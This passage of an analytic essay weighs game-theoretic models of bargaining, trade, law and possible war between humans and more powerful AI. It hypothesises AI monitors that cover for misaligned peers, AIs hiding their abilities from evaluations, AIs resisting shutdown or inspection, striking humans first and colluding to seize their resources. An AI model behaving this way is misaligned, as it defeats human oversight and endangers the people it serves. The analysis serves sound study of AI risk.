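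Steven Byrnes, who debated this with Barnett, doubts that such norms would hold. Most people care what their neighbours think of them, so they help to enforce shared rules even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage. AIs without this motive would follow the rules only when someone could force them to. Byrnes adds that a bargain with much stronger AIs could amount to extortion, on terms that would get worse as humans had less to offer. Barnett replies that AI would create so much wealth that even then humans could probably retire comfortably and be no worse off than if AI had never existed, though he acknowledges that he has not fully defended this. Growth makes such a retirement easier to fund, but someone still needs a reason to pay for it, whether that is alignment or, as the economist Robin Hanson hopes, a law that all parties accept.

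The retirement might not satisfy people who also want to be able to correct the AI. Mohseni shows that an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would let them do so only if its alignment were at least:

ρg / (ρg + c)

Here c is how much weight people place on control compared with consumption, g is how far the AI is achieving its goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ is how likely people are to use full control to correct it. If c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and ρ is 0.8, the AI needs an alignment of 0.67 to accept oversight. If ρ is only 0.2, it needs 0.33. The AI therefore has to care more about humans to accept effective oversight than to accept oversight that people seldom use. The required alignment does not rise with the AI's capability, and the AI needs it even if its goal is easy to satisfy. An AI needs less alignment to give people material comfort than to give them the power to overrule it,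 and Pettit's account of freedom requires that power.

### Selection among AIs

So far the model has treated AI as one party with fixed goals. In practice, developers copy some AI systems and retire others, and those that hold on to more resources may spread faster, which puts generous systems at a disadvantage. If aligned AIs leave humans a share of 0.2 and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned ones keep a quarter more and gradually take over, unless someone penalises them.

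Mohseni adds monitors, who catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The penalty can be anything that reduces the AI's resources, including customers leaving or a developer retiring it. A few misaligned AIs can spread through an aligned population only if their expected loss, σq, is smaller than x_a, the share that aligned AIs leave to humans.

The result is more fragile if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because misaligned ones do not report each other. Suppose monitors catch 80% of offenders when nearly all AIs are aligned (q₀ = 0.8), and a caught offender loses half its resources (σ = 0.5). The first few misaligned AIs lose 40% on average. They keep 60% of their resources while aligned AIs keep 80%, so they die out. But detection falls as they become more common, and there is a tipping point at:

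1 − x_a / (σq₀) = 1 − 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

Misaligned AIs still lose an average of 24% and decline when they make up 40% of all AIs, but they lose only 16% and take over when they make up 60%. Aligned AIs are harder to protect when they are more generous. If they left humans 30% instead of 20%, the tipping point would fall to a misaligned share of 25%, because a misaligned AI would gain more by keeping everything.

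Humans also could not rely on one very well aligned AI to look after them. The other AIs could leave the giving to it and grow faster by keeping what they had, until it controlled too little to support anyone. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch. This avoids the tipping point, but the monitors must be able to understand what they are watching.

The conclusion depends on AIs spreading in proportion to how much they keep. Developers who choose which systems to copy might choose the generous ones, as breeders choose gentle dogs, and competition would then favour alignment. They could do this only while they controlled the copying and could tell generous systems from those that merely seemed generous.

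### Unequal partners in nature

Very unequal partners have lived together for a long time, but this may not show that humans and machines could do the same, because the stronger partner can take control of the weaker one and later stop needing it. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and almost all complex organisms still depend on them. But most of their genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, so the host now controls them. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion altogether after it acquired another way of doing an essential job that the mitochondrion had done.

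Something similar happened to working horses. Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that feed had become cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land and horses needed much human care. Once engines could do the pulling, owners had better uses for that land and labor. In the model's terms, humans had become independent of horses and wanted the resources horses used.

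Bees have done better, although they are far less intelligent than humans and most people feel little affection for them. Farmers protect them because many crops need pollination, which is hard to replace. This fits Mohseni's first result, in which the stronger partner's need protects the weaker one however large the gap in ability. Cheap robot pollinators would weaken that protection. Bees benefit, but beekeepers decide where the hives go and how much honey to leave in them.

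Domesticated animals depend even more on people. Their owners control their food and breeding, and many species have become far more numerous as a result. Mohseni points out that in a lasting partnership with a much stronger AI, humans might be the domesticated side, the outcome that people hoping for a mutual partnership want to avoid. Smith is optimistic about jobs but has a similar worry about power. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) observes that people keep rabbits rather than tigers because they can restrain a rabbit, and he expects humans to spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger".

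Unlike horses facing the tractor, humans can see the threat coming and organise against it. They can track how much of what AI needs still requires human work, as Mohseni recommends, and negotiate while much of it does. They would need terms that would continue to bind the AI after it became stronger, and tests that it could not fool by hiding its ability.

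## Breakdown while power is shifting, and what law can do

A growing AI might agree to terms meant to protect humans permanently, but humans would have little reason to rely on those terms if the AI could one day break them without penalty. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can make a changing gap in power more dangerous than a wide but stable one, because the side losing power may decide to fight while it can still win. According to Premise 4, inequality ends in domination or breakdown, and the commitment problem is one way breakdown could happen.

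### Why a declining side may fight early

War destroys things that both sides want, so two sides that know their chances of winning should normally prefer to settle. Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the example of two sides that each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the disputed resources. Each would get 40% of the resources on average by fighting, so both would do better with any split that gave each more than 40%.

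In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained how a settlement can still fail when power is shifting. In a simple version of his argument, two sides divide resources worth 1 in every period. The declining side has a chance p of winning a war now and a lower chance q from the next period onwards. War costs it c per period, and the winner keeps all the resources from then on. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a side values the next period compared with this one. For the declining side, war now is worth:

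(p − c) / (1 − d)

If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive in this period is everything, which is worth 1. From the next period, the rising side needs to offer only as much as the declining side could then expect from war. Peace is therefore worth at most:

1 + d(q − c) / (1 − d)

Suppose p is 0.8, c is 0.05 and d is 0.9. War now is worth 7.5, and peace is worth at most 0.55 + 9q, so war is the better choice if q is below about 0.77. A side that expects its chance of winning to fall from 80% to 75% will attack, even if its rival offers it everything today, because one good period cannot make up for worse terms in all the later ones. The rising side would also prefer to avoid this war and would promise better terms later, but nobody could hold it to the promise.

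Making war more damaging does little to prevent it. If c rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the threshold for q falls only from 0.77 to 0.76, because a more damaging war also reduces what the rising side must offer later. Slowing the shift in power helps much more. A fall from 80% to 50% in a single period leads to war, but the same fall at 2.5 percentage points a period does not, because the rising side can compensate its rival for each small loss as it happens.

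These results assume that both sides know the odds, that one war settles the matter permanently, and that the rising side later drives the hardest bargain it can. The declining side must also care about the future. With d at 0.5, it would attack only if it expected its chance of winning to fall below 55%.

### Humans as the declining side

Goldstein expects humans to be the declining side in a conflict with AI. Developers can make AI more capable by using more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. The sudden gains worry him most, because they leave less time to find allies or reach an agreement. He compares the situation to 1981, when Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI that expected humans to launch a similar preventive attack might attack them first.

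Some agreements would themselves shift power. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger in the next negotiation, and if it accepts an off switch, it becomes weaker. Countries face the same problem when they negotiate over high ground such as the Golan Heights, since whoever holds it gains a military advantage.

The two sides might also disagree about who would win a war. If each thought it had a 70% chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each would expect to get 56% of the original resources by fighting, and no division could give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI because they have never fought a war, they may interpret the same evidence differently, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win one. Many people may also refuse to believe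 that an AI could fight at all, and so put humans' chances at 100%.

Goldstein treats humanity and AI as two sides, each able to act as a single agent. But humans, the side supposedly losing power, are currently funding AI's growth. Companies that profit from better AI have little reason to attack it, and a country that stopped developing it while others continued might fall behind them. These incentives make a preventive war less likely than the formula suggests, but they also make it harder for humans to agree to slow down.

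His analysis covers only AI with roughly human-level power. If one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, and the bargaining model is of little use. The danger of a real war is therefore greatest when the two sides are close in power. This complicates the pessimistic claim, which treats a rough match as a condition of living as equals. If machines pass through human level quickly, the match comes when each side could plausibly win and at least one is afraid to wait.

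### Halting development

Humans could stop AI from growing stronger without fighting it. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. After the first period, humans can halt development and keep the current agreement, or let development continue and bargain again with a more capable and more independent AI. They halt development if the later agreement would give them less than the current one does.

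The bargaining example from the previous section shows how much both sides can lose this way. In it, an AI with a capability of 10 leaves humans 24% of the resources, which gives humans a payoff of 0.70 and the AI an output of 7.6. If development continues, the AI's capability rises to 100, but it also gains bargaining power and leaves humans only 13%. Their payoff would fall to 0.48, so they halt development. If the stronger AI instead gave them 30%, their payoff would be 0.78 and its output would be 70. Both sides would be better off than under the halt, but humans have no reason to believe that the AI would give them 30% once it could leave them only 13%.

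Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in the first period to giving humans a share later, humans would never halt when both sides could gain by going on. Enough alignment also solves the problem, because an AI that cares about humans would offer them decent terms without having promised to. Humans also need to know when to halt, and they may not be able to learn this from evaluations, since a capable AI that expects to be stopped has a reason to hide its ability whether or not it is aligned.

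Goldstein proposes capping how quickly AI improves. The arithmetic of gradual decline supports this, and it suggests a use for Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November 2026 to limit how far AI may surpass people. If that limit rose slowly and predictably, it could reduce the danger of war even if it let machines become far more capable than people.

### Keeping a conflict limited

Goldstein also asks what would stop a war between humans and AI from becoming total. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

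Human enemies often settle on limits without discussing them, because some lines are obvious to both sides. Goldstein takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose examples include coastlines and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits tend to hold when each side has something similar to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities to protect its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. Its data centres may be inside human cities, and a biological weapon would threaten only humans.

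This is some of the best support for premise 3, since it shows how a difference in structure could make a conflict worse even between equally powerful sides. Goldstein suggests giving AI physical bodies or a territory of its own, perhaps in Antarctica. Another idea is to publish a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. These measures would give both sides comparable things to lose without requiring the machines to think or feel as humans do. But he does want AI to analyse evidence similarly to humans, so that the two sides are more likely to agree about the odds.

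### Hanson's case for shared law

Ordinary people rarely face these problems with their neighbours, because a court can hold both sides to their promises. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that law could do the same between humans and machines of any ability. When he asked his students what kind of robots they would like, most wanted weak, stupid and short-lived ones. Experts at a workshop would accept very capable robots but insisted that the robots have the right values.

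Hanson thinks both groups were looking for the wrong thing. Someone forced to move abroad would want a country with cheap goods, demand for their skills and little danger of theft or violence. They would be unlikely to choose a country because its people were sickly or had given certain answers to a survey about values. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, he wants them to be as productive as possible and law-abiding enough to keep the peace. Later, when humans have few skills left to sell, they would be like retired people living abroad on their savings, safe if the robots respected their property. He is more hopeful that robots would respect it if they use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

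If Hanson is right, peace requires neither equal ability nor similar motives. But the retired humans would not be the robots' equals in every sense. He promises them "a comfortable if not central place", which could leave them with no part in common decisions. He also concedes that large numbers of immigrants might vote to overturn the law that protects the natives. The ability to copy robots would make that danger much worse.

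*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that an AI that wanted people to do well would, in principle, be far better for them than one that only traded with them. That is a good reason to try to build such an AI, but Hanson's proposal would still be useful if nobody knew how to build one.

### AI under current law

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that an AI system currently has no legal rights or duties, however capable it is. Its creator owns it and may copy, alter or delete it, and the authorities will protect that right. People who make deals with an AI have no legal duty to keep them, and the owner can take whatever the AI earns.

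In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) also notes that AI agents lack legal personhood, so they cannot hold rights and duties of their own. But they can already do things that the law forbids people to do. He describes a founder who hires AI agents instead of staff and leaves them unsupervised. One may breach a website's terms while collecting data, another may copy a patented design, and a third may mislead investors with inflated forecasts. It is unclear how far the founder is liable. Kolt calls such agents subjects of law in practice because their conduct either complies with the law or violates it, even though they are not legal persons.

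Recent laws in California and New York deal with this by regulating developers. Kolt points out that both refer to the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The laws therefore cover machine conduct that resembles a serious crime without making the machine a person who could commit one.

Kolt expects AI agents to use the law as well. An agent that buys market data would benefit from a contract, and might need a court if the supplier failed to deliver. Companies already own property, make contracts and sue, so this kind of legal standing is not limited to humans. Legislators could give AI the same abilities without first deciding whether it is conscious or has Rawls's two moral powers.

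### Rights to trade

Salib and Goldstein propose doing so to prevent war. They begin with a game in which humans and a partly misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. "Attack" includes any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans.

| Who attacks | Human payoff | AI payoff |
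|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Humans only | 5,000 | 0 |
| AI only | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both sides | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither had attacked. The exact numbers are not important to Salib and Goldstein. They assume that an attacker can seize the loser's resources, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that the most is destroyed when both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

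A law against deleting the AI could keep the peace, but that peace would be fragile. Suppose the AI's owner could still make it work constantly, which would give humans 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans would prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the law would last, because every improvement in its treatment would leave humans with less.

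Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which allow both sides to gain. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce that agreement, but not a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war would leave the loser no court to sue in. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges it has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

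That total leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. To pass 5,000, the discount factor has to be above 0.9994 per exchange. This is plausible if exchanges are daily, since it means valuing next year at no less than about 80% of this year, but much less plausible if they are monthly, since the figure is then more than 99%. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, trade is worth more than an attack if each exchange brings in over 500. The proposal therefore depends on trade being frequent or very profitable.

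Even when trade is better for both sides, each should attack if it expects the other to. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game, in which humans can trust an AI or try to shut it down first, and both peace and mutual attack are stable. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should risk it only if the other is more likely than not to cooperate, but at 10,000 a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help build this trust by showing them that humans intend to trade.

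Trade seems to discourage fighting among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But in these cases both sides were human, and neither could multiply its strength within a few years.

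The rights would also leave machines well short of equality. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, and compare them with foreign companies and non-citizens, who can enforce contracts but often can't vote. They think giving AIs rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would make humans less safe. Their proposal is meant to prevent war between humans and AIs, and it could succeed without making them equals.

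Salib and Goldstein's argument does not cover AI so powerful that it could reliably overpower humanity, because such an AI might "simply not need anything from humans" and face no danger in attacking them. They expect this group to be smaller than many people think, because of comparative advantage. But Mohseni objects that as an AI becomes independent of humans, it loses both the gains from trading with them and the reason to respect their contracts.

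### Who would enforce the law

The main objection to relying on law is that somebody has to enforce it. A court can order a powerful AI to return a stolen power station, but if the AI can defeat the police, the order works only if the AI agrees to comply. Mohseni argues that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. An AI enforcer keeps humans safe only if it cares about them, and a built-in constraint is a form of alignment. Relying on law would therefore move the problem of alignment to the enforcer without solving it.

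AI could gain influence over the law well before any such confrontation. Kolt notes that AI can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. He expects superhuman enforcement to both strengthen and undermine legal institutions, and suggests that legal rules may become easier for AI agents to manipulate. If AI wrote and applied most of the law, a machine might always be able to pursue its aims legally.

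The best reply to the objection is that many AIs could enforce the law for their own reasons. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom a smaller group tries to dominate. This can protect members who have almost no power, as long as nobody is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose 98 independent AIs have one unit of power each and all humans together have two. An AI that seized human land would face opponents with 99 units in total. The AIs that punished offenders would grow more capable as other AIs did, so the threat of punishment would not fade as a purely human threat might.

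The 98 AIs could still agree to rob the humans together. The essay gives two self-interested reasons why they might not. First, an organiser would have to win over a majority without a single AI reporting the plan, and the others would punish a failed plot. Second, a successful robbery would set a precedent. If humans owned 2% of everything, dividing it up would add only about 2% to each AI's wealth. An AI would lose overall if the robbery made it more than about two percentage points more likely to be the next victim and lose everything.

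These reasons weaken if humans are an obvious special case. An AI could then expect the robbery to stop with humans, and could guess without asking that other AIs would join in. The essay therefore recommends a single law for everyone, a wide variety of machines and human-machine mixtures, and plenty of trade and friendship between them. This conflicts with Goldstein's idea of an AI state and with the separate constitutions that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise as a possibility. Clear borders could help limit a war once it had begun, but would also make it easier for machines to unite against humans. Goldstein's other suggestion, that each AI should identify with an existing human state, fits better with a shared law.

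The protection also requires the AIs to be independent of one another. Salib and Goldstein think that the first AI of human-level ability might crowd out investment in others, and that millions of copies with the same goals would act as one party. Ninety-eight copies of one model would then be a single agent with 98 units of power. Even with several different models, three that together outweighed everyone else could conspire much more easily than 98 could. So peace may depend more on how many separate parties there are, and how power is divided among them, than on whether any of them matches a human.

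It is also hard to know how much of the law's present stability comes from human sympathy. The essay suggests looking at people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as hated minorities, and guesses that they usually fare better than they would without law. But its author had not studied this closely, and Hume's account of how Europeans treated the peoples they colonised gives reason to doubt it. The Europeans kept enforcing contracts and property rights among themselves while denying them to others, and a group of machines might treat humans the same way.

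The other main reply is that humans could secure commitments early. Mohseni recommends building the means to bind AI while humans can still halt its development, because anything they negotiate later will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Those means would have to work against a party that might eventually outthink humans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that the ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it, since rivals may rush to commit to incompatible positions. For example, if humans had irrevocably committed to shutting down any AI that resisted inspection, and an AI had irrevocably committed to resisting, neither could back down.

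Early commitments are most useful if they create enforcers who will still be strong later. Before a town gives an AI control of its floodgates, the council could require the operator to share the plans with an independent rival and pay that rival to keep a second system ready. If the first AI later demanded harsher terms, the town could switch to the second system. If the council waited until only one AI could keep the houses dry, it would need that AI's permission to bring in a competitor.
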